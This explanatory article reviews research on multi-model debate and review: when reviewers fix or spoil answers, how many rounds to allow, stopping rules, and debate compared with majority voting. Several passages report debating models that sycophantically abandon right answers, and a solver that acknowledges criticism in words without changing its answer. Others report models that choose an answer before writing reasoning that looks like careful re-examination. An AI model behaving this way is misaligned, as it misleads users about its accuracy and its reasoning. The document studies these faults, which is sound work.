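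All seven teams scored 0.7 to 3.3 points below their strongest member working alone. With nearly 65,000 verdicts per team, even the smallest of these differences is unlikely to be due to chance.

The largest loss came in a team of three different models, which scored 84.52% together and 87.81%, 85.96% and 76.89% individually. The weaker graders clearly held back the strongest, but that could happen without much persuasion. The team still beat its members' average of 83.6%, and the two weaker graders could also have outvoted the strongest in a plain vote.

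A team of three copies of Qwen3-4B, the strongest model, is a better test because it had no weak member. Its accuracy fell from 87.81% to 87.04%. Laddha and colleagues report that when the copies disagreed at first, a grader with the right verdict abandoned it in 35% to 40% of cases. The overall loss was under one percentage point, so either the copies seldom disagreed or graders with the wrong verdict switched to the right one nearly as often.

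The researchers suggest that debate does badly here because a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" gives the graders little to discuss. A grader can pass on a confident mistake while giving the others little to examine. But all the graders had the reference answer, so one facing two opponents could have checked it again.

### Sycophancy between debaters

*Sycophancy* usually means a model's tendency to agree with its user. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang et al., 2025) applies the term to debates between models, and defines a sycophantic debater as one that agrees excessively with another, putting harmony above the task.

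They looked at debates that began with at least one model right and at least one wrong, and measured how often these ended without every model right, which they call disagreement collapse. In peer debates between two models, using Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, the rate was 55% to 63% on MMLU-Pro and 80% to 86% on CommonSenseQA. With three models, it was 27% to 37% on MMLU-Pro and 43% to 52% on CommonSenseQA.

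A debate counts as a collapse if the model with the right answer gives in, but also if the model with the wrong answer ignores a good argument and the two still disagree at the end. These rates therefore don't measure how often a debater gave way. The lower rates with three models may be partly due to groups in which two of the three were right to begin with.

Yao and colleagues then gave each debater one of eight personalities, ranging from a "troublemaker" that reasons independently and is willing to disagree to a "peacemaker" that seeks agreement even at the expense of accuracy. Groups made up only of peacemakers did worst, and groups that mixed the two types did best. This makes sense if both faults make answers less accurate. When one debater is right and the other wrong, we want the first to hold firm and the second to give way. But nobody knows in advance which debater should get which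 personality.

### From a noticed error to a corrected answer

A reviewer's criticism can also fail to have any effect. For a review to fix a wrong answer, four things normally have to happen:

1. **Detection.** The reviewer notices that the answer is wrong.
2. **Diagnosis.** It correctly identifies what is wrong with it.
3. **Uptake.** The writer changes its answer in response.
4. **Repair.** The new answer is right.

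Suppose a reviewer detects 70% of wrong answers and correctly diagnoses 80% of those it detects. The writer changes its answer after 60% of the correct diagnoses, and 75% of the new answers are right. The fix rate is then

0.70 × 0.80 × 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.252

Out of 100 wrong answers, the reviewer detects 70 and correctly diagnoses 56. The writer changes about 34 of those and gets about 25 right. Each of the four steps succeeds about 60% of the time or more, but together they leave about three quarters of the errors uncorrected. A perfect reviewer would raise the fix rate only to 45%, because the writer would still ignore 40% of the criticisms and get a quarter of its revisions wrong.

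The calculation slightly understates the fix rate, since a writer can recover from a wrong diagnosis, as GPT-3.5 did with the gift bags.

*Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured several of these steps on 4,181 competition math problems from Omni-MATH. It compared two ways of organizing copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. In the first, a pipeline, one copy plans, a second solves the problem and a third reviews the solution. In the second, a peer group, three copies discuss the problem and can submit an answer only if all three approve it.

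| | Pipeline with a reviewer | Peer group |
|---|---|---|
| Objections aimed at an answer that was really wrong | 86.1% | 64.4% |
| Answer changed after a sound objection | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| Answer right after a sound objection | 5.1% | 28.6% |
| Right answer kept after a mistaken objection | 92% | 71% |
| First submitted answer right | 72.8% | 78.6% |

The pipeline's reviewer was more reliable, but the solver usually didn't act on its criticism. In one case the reviewer supplied a corrected final answer, but the pipeline submitted the old one. The peers raised far more false alarms but acted on nearly every sound objection, and their first submissions were more accurate.

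(Both arrangements could try again after a checker with the answer key had rejected a submission, which raised their final scores to 85.2% and 89.2%. Without an answer key, the first submission is what matters. A single copy got 57.4% of its first submissions right, though it used far fewer tokens.)

The pipeline's low fix rate is only partly due to low uptake. When the pipeline changed an answer after a sound objection, the new answer was right only about 15% of the time (5.1/33.6), compared with about 31% for the peers. If the pipeline had acted on 93.5% of sound objections but had been no better at repairs, it would have fixed about 14% of the answers, half as many as the peers.

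The study also seems to count an objection as sound whenever the answer was wrong. If the reviewer's explanation was poor, the solver may have had good reason to disregard it, and the failure was in the reviewer's diagnosis. The peers take up objections partly because their rules let any one of them block an answer by refusing to approve it. The others can't carry on regardless, as the solver in the pipeline can.

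### What responsiveness costs

The same experiment measured the trade-off between the two faults. The peers were almost three times as likely as the pipeline to act on a sound objection, and more than three times as likely to act on a mistaken one.

Out of 100 objections in the pipeline, about 86 are sound and lead to 4 fixes, while 14 are mistaken and spoil about 1 right answer. Out of 100 objections among the peers, about 64 are sound and lead to 18 fixes, while 36 are mistaken and spoil about 10. The peers gain 8 answers and the pipeline gains 3, so being responsive paid off here. (This is a rough estimate, because it assumes that changing a right answer always makes it wrong.)

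Revising this readily would not help with a worse reviewer. If only half of the objections had been sound, the peers would have introduced as many errors as they fixed. By the earlier estimate, if the writer were right 90% of the time, at most about 30% of GPT-4o's rejections of programs would be justified, so a writer as responsive as these peers would become less accurate.

When Yang, Jiang and colleagues let the pipeline review its work more thoroughly before submitting, the share of first submissions that were right rose from 72.8% to 74.8%, but their measure of harm from misleading reviews more than doubled, from 0.083 to 0.183. The peers scored 0.313 on the same measure.

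They also tried two ways of making the solver pay more attention to the criticism. The first required the solver to acknowledge the criticism in words, but uptake fell from 33.6% to 17.5% and first-submission accuracy from 72.8% to 71.0%. The solver could follow the instruction by mentioning the criticism without changing its answer. The second put the reviewer's advice directly in the text the solver was working from, and 74.5% of first submissions were right.

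The researchers take the second result as a sign that models act on criticism more readily when it is presented to them directly. But uptake in this version was only 22.7%, higher than with the forced acknowledgment and lower than in the original pipeline, which was less accurate. Something other than uptake must have produced at least part of the gain in accuracy, so the case for this remedy is weak.

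A smaller test with Google's Gemma 3 27B on 835 of the problems gives another reason not to aim for uptake alone. The pipeline acted on only 9.2% of sound objections, while the peers acted on 74.2%. Yet this time the pipeline was more accurate, getting 43.4% of first submissions right against the peers' 38.3%. Perhaps the Gemma peers also persuaded one another to abandon more right answers.

Anyone who builds such a system could measure both faults by taking questions with known answers, giving the writer some criticisms known to be sound and others known to be false, and recording how often it changes its answer after each kind. The test should include both kinds because a writer that accepts everything would look perfect if all the criticism were sound. The climate test had the opposite problem, since it used only false criticism and so favored models that never give way.

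### Agreeing in words and changing an answer

A model's comments on another's argument can be a poor guide to what it does with its own answer. The solver that acknowledged a criticism without acting on it is one example.

Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, studied this by having groups of two or three models, including several versions of GPT-5.6, debate 50 political and social questions. At each turn, a model replied to another's argument, said how strongly it agreed with it, and gave its current position on the question. An instruction set the tone for each turn. A friendly tone meant looking for common ground, and a hostile one meant testing the other model's position for weaknesses.

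Tone greatly affected stated agreement. Models given friendly instructions strongly agreed in 70.7% to 96.3% of their replies, depending on the group, compared with 9.5% to 19.3% for models given hostile instructions. A separate model that read the replies without seeing the ratings mostly judged the level of agreement the same way, so the ratings generally matched what the replies said.

The models rarely changed their positions. A model chose the same option in its first and last answers in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons. In the two-model debates, a single turn changed the chosen option only about 4% to 5% of the time.

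These questions had no correct answers, so a model that kept its opinion about a social issue after hearing the other side may have been reasonable rather than stubborn. We also can't infer from the experiment how often the same models would keep a wrong answer to a math problem after sound criticism. It does show that the tone of a transcript, polite or combative, is a poor guide to whether any model changed its position.

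Stated agreement was sometimes followed by a change of answer, though. In some of Qian's two-model debates, a model mildly disagreed with its partner, and the partner replied that it strongly agreed with the criticism. The partner then switched options every time if both models were from the GPT-5.6 family, and 55% of the time if they came from different families. Partners that replied with mild disagreement switched at most 3.1% of the time. Some models also became less sure of their reasons without changing their conclusion. After a peer's criticism, Qwen3.8-27B's most likely rating of its own earlier argument dropped from "completely agree" to "mostly agree" in 46 of 55 cases.

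### When a model makes up its mind

Ideally, a model in a debate reads the other argument and checks it before deciding to change its answer. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models follow that order.

Three copies of a model answered a question, read one another's responses and answered again. In a control called reflection, each copy saw only its own previous response. When a copy changed its answer, the researchers went back to the point after it had finished reading but before it wrote any reasoning, and made it choose an option immediately. If that choice matched the answer it had given after reasoning, they counted the change as settled before the reasoning began.

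| Model | Changes already settled, debate | Changes already settled, reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4% | 22.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.4% | 35.4% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 48.5% | 12.6% |

When Qwen changed its answer in a debate, it had usually chosen the new answer before it began explaining, and the reasoning that followed often elaborated on that choice. Someone reading the transcript could easily mistake this reasoning for a careful re-examination that led to the new answer.

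In a debate, the new answer is often already in another copy's message. In reflection, the model usually has to work through the problem again to find it, so we wouldn't expect the answer to be available before that work begins. This explains part of the gap between the columns, so the gap alone doesn't prove that debating models think less carefully.

Models that give way may still be responding to the arguments. Batra and colleagues showed Qwen either the other copies' final answers or their reasoning with the final answers removed. Seeing only the answers multiplied the odds of another copy's option, relative to Qwen's own, by about 1.8, compared with about 3.7 for seeing only the reasoning. On a logarithmic scale, reasoning accounted for 69% of the two effects combined.

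A model can evidently be influenced by an argument while reading it, but that doesn't show that the model has checked the argument. Some checks, such as a long calculation, are hard to do without writing anything down. They matter most for questions with numerical answers, which the forced-choice test left out. GPT-4o's switches in the experiment by Hao and colleagues also suggested that arguments influenced it without much checking.

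The apparent source of an argument mattered too. When the researchers swapped labels so that another copy's response appeared to be the model's own earlier one, the odds shifted toward that response by a factor of 2.1 to 3.7, depending on the model. The wording of the responses stayed the same, and moving them within the prompt had almost no effect. This preference for what looks like its own work could be one reason a model ignores sound criticism. The experiment measured influence, not accuracy, so it doesn't show whether hiding the labels would improve answers.

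A debater described as having a strong record on similar questions influenced all three models more than one described as having a poor record. Describing the debater as a professor instead of a member of the public made less difference, and a professor with a poor record had less influence than a debater with no description. Giving record more weight than title is sensible, but the models could not verify these descriptions, which were just phrases in a prompt.

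After three rounds, the share of questions on which all three copies agreed on a wrong answer was 3.1 to 7.4 points higher with debate than with reflection. Many of these wrong answers were held by a majority from the start. When the copies started out split two to one and ended in agreement, they chose the original majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time. This is fine when the majority is right, and for two of the models the vote after debate was about a point more accurate than the first vote. But the third copy's agreement adds little evidence that the answer is right if it came from reading the other two.

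## How many rounds to allow

A writer and a reviewer that can answer each other could continue indefinitely, and every round requires more model calls. Agreement isn't a reliable signal to stop, because models can also agree on a wrong answer. The developer therefore has to limit the number of rounds in advance and decide what happens if the models still disagree after the last one.

### A procedure with a limit

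The steps below mostly follow the UT Austin procedure for code review, adapted to answers in general:

1. The writer answers alone, and the user keeps a copy of this answer.
2. The reviewer reads the question and the answer. It either approves the answer or lists its objections, each with a location, a reason and, where possible, a way to check it.
3. The writer replies to each objection once. It changes the answer, rejects the objection with a reason, or runs a check and reports the result.
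4. The reviewer checks these replies once. It can withdraw an objection, maintain it, or point out a mistake in something the writer has just changed. It can't raise new objections to the rest of the answer.
5. The exchange ends. If the reviewer accepts the changes, the user takes the revised answer. If it withdraws all its objections, the user keeps the original. If they still disagree, a test settles the dispute, or a person does.

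Suppose the writer has correctly answered $75 to the coat question, and the reviewer objects that the rise and the cut cancel out. The writer replies that the raised price is $100 and a quarter of that is $25. In step 4 the reviewer can check this and withdraw the objection. Without step 4, the user would have to decide whether the objection was right.

The ban on new objections is an addition to the UT Austin procedure. An experiment described below found that reviewers tend to raise many false alarms when they look for errors a second time.

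Reaching the limit doesn't make an answer right, according to the UT Austin slides. The writer should state exactly which claim is still in dispute before a person takes over. If no test or person is available, keeping the original is a sensible default when the writer is usually right. When the reviewer is much stronger than the writer, as Claude was when it reviewed GPT-5.5's programs, the reviewer's version is probably the better choice.

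Nobody seems to have tested exactly this sequence, but there is evidence about most of its parts.

### What repetition does to accuracy

Suppose every round fixes the same share *f* of the wrong answers and breaks the same share *r* of the right ones. We can then apply the single-round formula again and again, each time starting from the accuracy that the last round produced. After *n* rounds, a writer that started at accuracy *a* reaches

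*L* + (1 − *f* − *r*)ⁿ · (*a* − *L*), where *L* = *f* / (*f* + *r*)

*L* is the break-even accuracy from the single-round case. If *f* and *r* add up to less than 1, accuracy moves steadily toward *L*, falling if it starts above *L* and rising if it starts below.

When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, *f* was 0.30 and *r* was 0.123, so *L* is about 71%.

| Rounds | Starting at 91.4% | Starting at 50% |
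|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 59% |
| 2 | 78% | 64% |
| 3 | 75% | 67% |
| Very many | 71% | 71% |

This is only an illustration, because Xiang and colleagues ran a single review. They measured only the first step from 91.4%, and the later steps assume that the rates stay the same, which they probably wouldn't. The easiest errors get fixed first, which lowers *f*, and right answers that survive one review may be more likely than average to survive another, which would lower *r*. The reviewer also returned the final program, so in a second round GPT-5.5 would often have been reviewing its own code, and its rates were quite different on its own drafts.

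The formula also suggests that later rounds add little when review works well. At the rates Claude achieved on GPT-5.5's drafts, accuracy would rise from 71.6% to 89.7% after one round, 92.4% after two and 92.8% after three. The first round would provide about 85% of the total gain.

Extra rounds help much more if something keeps right answers from being changed to wrong ones. With *f* still at 0.30 but *r* at zero, a writer that starts at 91.4% would reach about 97% after three rounds. This is why self-correction looked so good in the early studies, which used an answer key, and why a reliable test is more useful than another opinion.

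Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived this formula and compared it with five rounds of same-model revision by eight models. They estimated the rates from one round, and the predicted curves fit the later rounds closely. For Llama 3 8B, both rates stayed nearly constant, and accuracy reached the same level whether the researchers started it at 0%, 100% or in between. But each model received only the question and its latest answer, with no criticism. A long debate between two models gives them more to respond to, and the rates may change as the debate continues.

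We also can't assume that rates measured for separate steps will accurately predict their combined effect. In *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026), Mistral solved arithmetic problems and small systems of equations, then solved them again after reading a solution by Llama 3.2. Qwen 2.5 then checked the answer and replaced it if it looked wrong. Multiplying the rates of the two steps gave a good estimate of the combined effect on average. But when Reitich used rates from one set of problems to predict final accuracy on another, applying the same rates to all problem types gave predictions that were off by 12 percentage points on the equations and 11 on the hardest arithmetic. Using separate rates for each type reduced these errors to 2 and 6 points.

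### Reviewing the same work again

*More Rounds, More Noise* (Song, 2026) directly tested whether a second review finds more errors. The experiment reused the 30 texts with five planted errors each, and Claude Opus 4.6 did all the reviewing in fresh sessions. One condition stopped after a single review. In the others, a second session followed, and the amount of the earlier exchange it saw varied by condition. The table gives averages per text.

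| What the second reviewer saw | Planted errors found | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No second review | 2.64 | 5.2 | 37.6% |
| The work and the first reviewer's questions | 2.96 | 9.2 | 29.3% |
| The work, the questions and an author's answers | 3.03 | 8.5 | 30.3% |
| Only the work | 3.10 | 9.7 | 26.3% |

(The single review scores higher here than the 28.6% in Song's earlier study because Song improved the program that matches findings to errors.)

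Song tested a fourth variant, with three rounds, only in a pilot on ten texts. It scored 21.6%, compared with 27.0% for two rounds with answers and 36.6% for a single review.

The second review found more errors but also raised many false alarms. With the author's answers available, it added about nine false alarms for each new error, and it found no new errors in half of the texts. In one piece of code, the first review had found three real errors. The second added seven findings, but only one was real, and the others included style points and far-fetched edge cases. Song's explanation is that a reviewer asked for new errors will report some even when it can't find any more real ones.

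The reviewers also sometimes criticized the author's answers instead of the text. In the pilot, Song asked them to check those answers as well, and in one case three of the four new findings were about the answers. Telling reviewers to treat the answers only as reference reduced false alarms slightly, from 11.4 to 10.5 per text.

Song's evidence is too limited to support the conclusion that exactly one round is best. The study has one author and tests one model on 30 texts, with errors planted by the same model. The condition with a fresh second review ran only once. The scoring also penalizes a reviewer for reporting the same error twice, which happens more often with two reviews. Without duplicates, a rough calculation from the averages gives F1 scores of about 41% for one review and 37% for two with answers. A single review still scores higher, but its lead is about half what it was with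 duplicates counted.

F1 also penalizes false alarms heavily, and nobody revised the texts, so we don't know how the extra findings would have affected them. A programmer who can dismiss a false alarm by running a test might accept more of them to find 61% of the errors instead of 53%. The experiment does show fairly well that asking a reviewer to search the same work again is inefficient. It did not test a re-check limited to the writer's replies, as in step 4 above.

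### Why long debates look so inaccurate

Long debates end in wrong answers much more often than short ones. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran 7,300 tasks, including medical, financial, ethical and programming questions, mostly with groups of three, five or seven models. Most debates had a limit of five rounds and ended early if the models agreed. About a quarter ended after one round, and 36.7% went to five or more.

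| Length | Right, share of all debates | Wrong, share of all debates | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 21.8% | 4.7% | 82% |
| More than one round | 34.1% | 39.4% | 46% |

In this experiment the models answered separately in the first round and saw one another's answers only from the second. A debate therefore ended after one round only if the models all agreed before any discussion, and most questions on which they did so are presumably easy. Hard questions cause disagreement, which makes debates longer, so the lower accuracy of longer debates doesn't show that debate made the answers worse.

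This selection effect can make long debates much less accurate than short ones even when discussion helps. Suppose the models agree at once on 50 easy questions and get 45 right. Another 50 questions are hard and lead to long debates. An immediate vote would get 15 of these right, and discussion raises that to 20. The short debates are then 90% accurate and the long ones 40%.

On six of the eight sets of tasks, Pitre and colleagues compared the majority's first answer with the final one. Debate changed a wrong majority answer to a right one in 20.7% of cases and a right one to a wrong one in 3.6%. Some of this gain may come from models that had first declined to answer, or from tools and documents that were available in some of the debates. The gain also depended on the task. On the ethics questions, debate corrected 3.3% of the answers and made 12.3% wrong.

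### What another exchange can add

In that experiment, 61% of the right answers came from debates that lasted more than one round. The majority might have been right from the start on many of those questions, so the figure doesn't measure how many answers were right because of the discussion. A better test is to compare the results of the same debates with what they would have been without discussion.

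In *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, Li, Liu and Yuen (2026) analyzed 6,525 debates on multiple-choice questions, each among three copies of one model. Keeping the first majority answer would have saved 251 right answers that were lost during debate, but it would also have prevented 804 corrections, lowering accuracy by 8.5 percentage points. Keeping the first answer would be the better policy only if losing a right answer were more than three times as bad as failing to correct a wrong one.

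Nearly all of these debates used three small models, which had many wrong answers to correct. Not all of the corrections came from exchanging arguments. In a follow-up experiment, copies that revised alone were 1.4 to 4.8 points less accurate than copies that debated, but their votes also tied more often. When the researchers gave ties partial credit, the gap was at most 1.6 points and close to zero in some settings.

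The first round of discussion also did the most harm. In 253 of the 6,925 debates in the main experiment, a correct majority turned into a wrong final answer, and 59% of these debates first went wrong in the first round. Limiting discussion to one round would therefore have prevented at most 41% of the losses.

In most other experiments with peer debate, accuracy also leveled off early. In a pilot for *When Order Matters* (2026), on 50 graduate-level science questions, most of the gain came by round four. *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?* (2026) reports that accuracy stayed close to its peak from round two to round five, while the cost kept rising. Across seven tests, *ARGORA* (2026), a system for structured discussion, often did at least as well with one round as with two or three. On M3MAD-Bench, Li and colleagues saw accuracy fluctuate from round to round and decline slightly on competition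 math.

Harder tasks can benefit from more rounds. *From Soliloquy to Agora* (2026) had models turn business problems into mathematical optimization problems and debate their solutions. On one test, accuracy rose from 54.1% to 79.3% in the first round and changed little afterward. On another, drawn from industrial problems, it kept rising through round three. *WISE* (2025) also reports that accuracy on questions about images rose steadily with more rounds. One of its graphs counts a question as solved if the right answer appeared in any round so far, so that measure can't fall, but the accuracy of the selected answers rose too.

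A reviewer may also need another round because the writer knows something that it doesn't, such as why a strange-looking line of code is there or which document a figure came from. Song's experiment might seem to count against this, since adding the author's answers raised F1 by only one point, which was not significant. But the "author" there was a new session that had seen only the work and the questions. It had no extra knowledge to share. (In judged debate, which a later section covers, rebuttals added nothing to the judges' accuracy.)

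It makes sense to allow another round when it brings in new information, such as a test result, a source or the answer to a specific question. Pitre and colleagues found that access to documents cut the failure rate on questions requiring several facts from 74.6% to 36.4%, while increasing the group from three models to seven made no significant difference. But new text doesn't always help. Llama 3.2 broke 28 of 357 working programs when Reitich asked it to revise them, and 100 when it also received material written by Mistral.

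### When to stop

Each rule for ending an exchange depends on an assumption about the models or the task.

| Stop when... | The rule assumes that... | It fails when... |
|---|---|---|
| a fixed number of rounds is over | the useful part comes early | a hard question needs one more exchange |
| the models agree | agreement means the answer is probably right | one model gave way, or all share an error |
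| the reviewer approves | the reviewer objects only to real faults | a strict reviewer never approves, or a lenient one misses errors |
| the models are confident | confidence reflects accuracy | discussion raises confidence in wrong answers |
| answers stop changing | further rounds would bring nothing new | the models have settled on a wrong answer |
| a test passes | the test covers what matters | the test is too weak |

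Agreement is easy to measure, but it means less when it forms only after discussion, since some models may have followed the others. Batra and colleagues tracked debates among three copies of a model for twelve rounds and found that the copies became less independent, so their combined votes amounted to fewer separate opinions.

Early agreement doesn't seem to be a reliable warning that a debate will fail. Pitre and colleagues report "premature consensus" in 71% of failed debates and only 20% of successful ones, but the model that labeled the failed debates was told that they had failed, while the one that labeled the successful debates wasn't told the outcome. In a separate set of 304 debates, half right and half wrong on the same questions, a labeler that was never told the outcome found premature consensus almost equally often in both halves. Confidence was no better as a guide, rising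 by an average of 10.5 points in debates that ended wrong and 5.5 points in those that ended right.

Morandi (2026), in *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, tested a more careful version of stopping on agreement, with GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as debaters. After each round, Claude gave a score *s* between 0 and 1 for how closely their positions matched. The stopping rule then added up

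log(probability of *s* if the debate has usefully converged / probability of *s* if it has not)

over all rounds so far. It stopped when the total rose above 2.94 or fell below −2.94, limits meant to keep each kind of error at 5%. In the paper's worked example, a score of 0.85 adds 4.71 and ends the debate at once, while a score near 0.55 adds almost nothing, so the debate continues. Morandi estimated the probabilities separately for each test, from 40 questions.

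On GSM8K, the rule stopped after 1.01 rounds on average and needed about a quarter of the model calls of a fixed five-round debate, with accuracy of 97.0% compared with 99.0% for the fixed debate. On MMLU, the scores looked the same whether the models had agreed on a right answer or a wrong one, so the total barely moved and 99.5% of the debates ran to the limit of eight rounds. These debates used about twice as much compute as five-round debates and were no more accurate (94.2% against 93.8%). However, simply stopping at the first agreement would not have revealed that agreement carried almost no information on that test.

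Other adaptive rules are based on signs that an exchange has become pointless. In *HCP-MAD* (2026), two different models stop when they agree or when they keep swapping answers. If they keep swapping, the question goes to a larger group. *CyberCorrect* (2026), a method for self-correction, allows at most three attempts and returns to the previous version if the estimated error gets worse. This protects right answers only if the estimate is good, but keeping earlier versions requires almost no extra resources.

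It isn't clear that adaptive stopping beats a short fixed limit. In *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?*, adaptive stopping improved some tasks but used more tokens, while a cutoff at round three gave the best average accuracy with the fewest tokens. *Meta-Moderator* (2026) trained a model to decide when a debate should stop and to choose the final answer. On GSM8K, accuracy was 83.8% when the model did both, 81.8% when it chose the answer after a fixed three rounds, and 79.4% when it decided only when to stop and a majority vote chose the answer. Choosing well among the answers seems to matter at least as much there as stopping at the right time, although stopping alone did better than choosing alone on two of the five tests.

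A stopping rule can also leave a question undecided. *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (2026) compares each debate with similar past debates whose outcomes are known, and estimates a cautious lower limit on the chance that the current answer is right. If this limit is high enough, the system accepts the answer. Otherwise the debate continues, and if the limit is still too low when the rounds run out, the question goes to a person. The method can cap how often the system accepts a wrong answer, provided that similar-looking debates are similarly reliable. That may not hold for a new kind of question, so the past debates need to come from the same sort of work as the new ones.

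## Peer debate compared with independent votes

Huang and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that peer debate can beat a single answer just because it collects several answers. A fairer test compares debate with a majority vote among independent answers, and several larger studies have since done this.

### What voting gains without discussion

Suppose a model answers a two-option question three times, and each answer independently has a 70% chance of being right. The majority is right if all three answers are right or exactly two are:

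0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

If three independent answers are each 70% likely to be correct, a majority vote is correct 78.4% of the time. With five answers, this rises to 83.7%. If three copies of a model debated and reached 78% accuracy, the debate would appear to have added eight points, but a vote without any discussion would have done as well.

The gain from voting depends on how the errors are spread over the questions. If the model always gets the same 70% of the questions right and the other 30% wrong, its three answers to any question agree, and voting changes nothing. On a two-option question where each answer has only a 40% chance of being right, voting lowers the chance to 35.2%. Real gains can therefore be small. When Hao and colleagues had five copies of GPT-4o vote, accuracy rose from 75.1% to 76.2%.

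A vote over very many answers from a model is almost always right on questions where the model's most common answer is right, and almost always wrong on the rest. Beyond that point, more votes don't improve accuracy. To beat a large vote, debate has to reach the right answer on questions where the most common initial answer was wrong.

### Debate and voting on seven tests

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the two effects. They had five copies of a model answer each question, then compared the majority vote on these first answers with the vote after the copies had debated. They tested three forms of debate on seven sets of questions, ranging from arithmetic to commonsense. The table gives average accuracy, with two rounds in each debate.

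| | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Majority vote on the first answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Debate, every copy reads all the answers | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Debate, each copy reads only some answers | 73.3% | 69.9% |
| Debate through one central copy | 65.5% | 60.9% |

The first two forms of debate beat a single answer, but no form beat the vote. Continuing to five rounds lowered the average in five of the six cases.

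Qwen's averages are slightly misleading, though, because voting's lead came from two tests: arithmetic (99% against 76% for the first form of debate) and GSM8K (94.0% against 88.7%). On the other five, debate averaged 70.3% and voting 69.1%. For Llama, voting was ahead on five of the seven tests. In smaller trials with Qwen2.5 32B and GPT-4, voting and the first form of debate scored within about a point of each other.

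Choi and colleagues also found that changing how final answers were extracted could reverse the ranking of debate and voting. On GSM8K, using the extraction method from the original debate experiment, debate scored 75.3% and voting 67.0%. When they instead told the models to end with the answer in a fixed format, voting scored 94.0% and debate 88.7%. The older method had evidently marked many right answers wrong, so some of the early gains from debate may have come from formatting.

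### Why debate might not help on average

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a simple mathematical model of debate. Each copy of the language model has a count for every possible answer, and the higher an answer's count, the more likely the copy is to give it. When a copy reads another copy's answer, it adds one to its count for that answer.

Suppose a question has two options, and a copy of the model has a count of 3 for the right one and 2 for the wrong one. It gives the right answer with probability 3/5, or 0.6. It then reads the answers of two other copies that started with the same counts, so each of their answers is also right with probability 0.6.

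| Right answers among the two | Probability | New counts | New chance of answering right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.36 | 5 and 2 | 5/7 = 0.714 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 4 and 3 | 4/7 = 0.571 |
| 0 | 0.16 | 3 and 4 | 3/7 = 0.429 |

The expected chance of answering right after reading is

0.36 × 5/7 + 0.48 × 4/7 + 0.16 × 3/7 = 4.2/7 = 0.6

which is what it was before. The same happens with any other numbers. If a copy's counts add up to *n*, a share *p* of them supports the right answer, and the copy reads *m* answers that are each right with probability *p*, it can expect *mp* of those to be right. Its new expected share is

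(*np* + *mp*) / (*n* + *m*) = *p*

The next round starts from the new share and again leaves the expected share unchanged. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. A single debate can still move a long way in either direction, but on average the movements toward and away from the right answer cancel out.

The proof covers only each copy's chance of being right, and debate can make the final vote slightly less accurate. Suppose three copies, each with a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one, all read the same three first answers, including their own. A vote on the first answers is right 64.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% after one round of debate. Because the copies all read the same answers, a mostly wrong first set makes all of them more likely to be wrong.

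Real debates fit this theory only roughly. On most of the seven tests, the copies' average accuracy changed little between the first round and the fifth, but on MMLU's formal logic questions, Qwen's fell from 49.4% to 40.5%. The published round-by-round figures also seem to start after the first exchange, so they may leave out the largest change. On arithmetic, a single Qwen answer was right 81.4% of the time, but the copies averaged only 54.0% in round one. The theory does not predict such a drop. Either debate made the copies less accurate, or it led them to write answers that the program couldn't parse.

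### When the proof does not apply

The mathematical model assumes that a copy counts answers and ignores the reasons for them. But if a copy can check the arguments, right answers should move it more than wrong ones. In the example above, if a right answer adds two to its count and a wrong answer adds one, the expected chance of answering right rises from 0.6 to about 0.65. If false arguments are more persuasive, so that wrong answers count double instead, it falls to about 0.55. In the experiments by Hao and colleagues, GPT-4o was close to the neutral case, where right and wrong answers count equally, because reading other copies' reasoning made it switch more often both from wrong to right and from right to wrong.

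The proof also assumes that the answers a copy reads are, on average, just as likely to be right as its own. A better- or worse-informed peer breaks this assumption. If the two peers are each right with probability 0.8, the copy's expected chance of being right rises to about 0.66, and if they are each right with probability 0.4, it falls to about 0.54.

However, the better-informed model can lose what the others gain. Choi and colleagues show that the average probability of being right in a mixed group stays the same if every member reads all the answers and all members hold their beliefs equally firmly. Suppose two models each have counts that add up to 5, and one is right with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.4. After each has read both answers, their expected probabilities of being right are 0.74 and 0.46. The average is still 0.6, which is lower than the 0.8 from asking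 the first model alone.

Other researchers have proved results more favorable to debate under different assumptions. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), the models state how confident they are, and the expected chance of a right answer rises if they are more confident when they are right. More varied first answers also raise the chance of success before the debate begins. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds each model's own critique of what it reads, and belief in the right answer tends to rise if the critique favors the truth. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes a proof by Hu and colleagues that debate can beat the first vote under certain conditions. It helps, for example, if at least one answer points strongly to the right idea.

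These proofs don't contradict Choi and colleagues, because each proof assumes that the models tell right answers from wrong ones better than chance during the debate. Only experiments can establish whether that is true.

Choi and colleagues ran one such experiment, using an answer key to make any copy that gave the right answer keep it for the rest of the debate. This raised Qwen's average from 71.6% to 83.6% in five-round debates where each copy read only some answers. They then tried rules that need no key, such as having a copy keep its answer whenever it matches the majority's. These helped too, but the best averaged 76.3%, just below the 76.9% Qwen reached by voting without a debate.

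In an earlier theory, Estornell and Liu (2024) are more pessimistic about debates between similar models. As *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) describes the theory, a model assigns weights to several possible interpretations of a question. For each answer it reads, the model multiplies the weight of every interpretation by the probability that this interpretation would have produced that answer.

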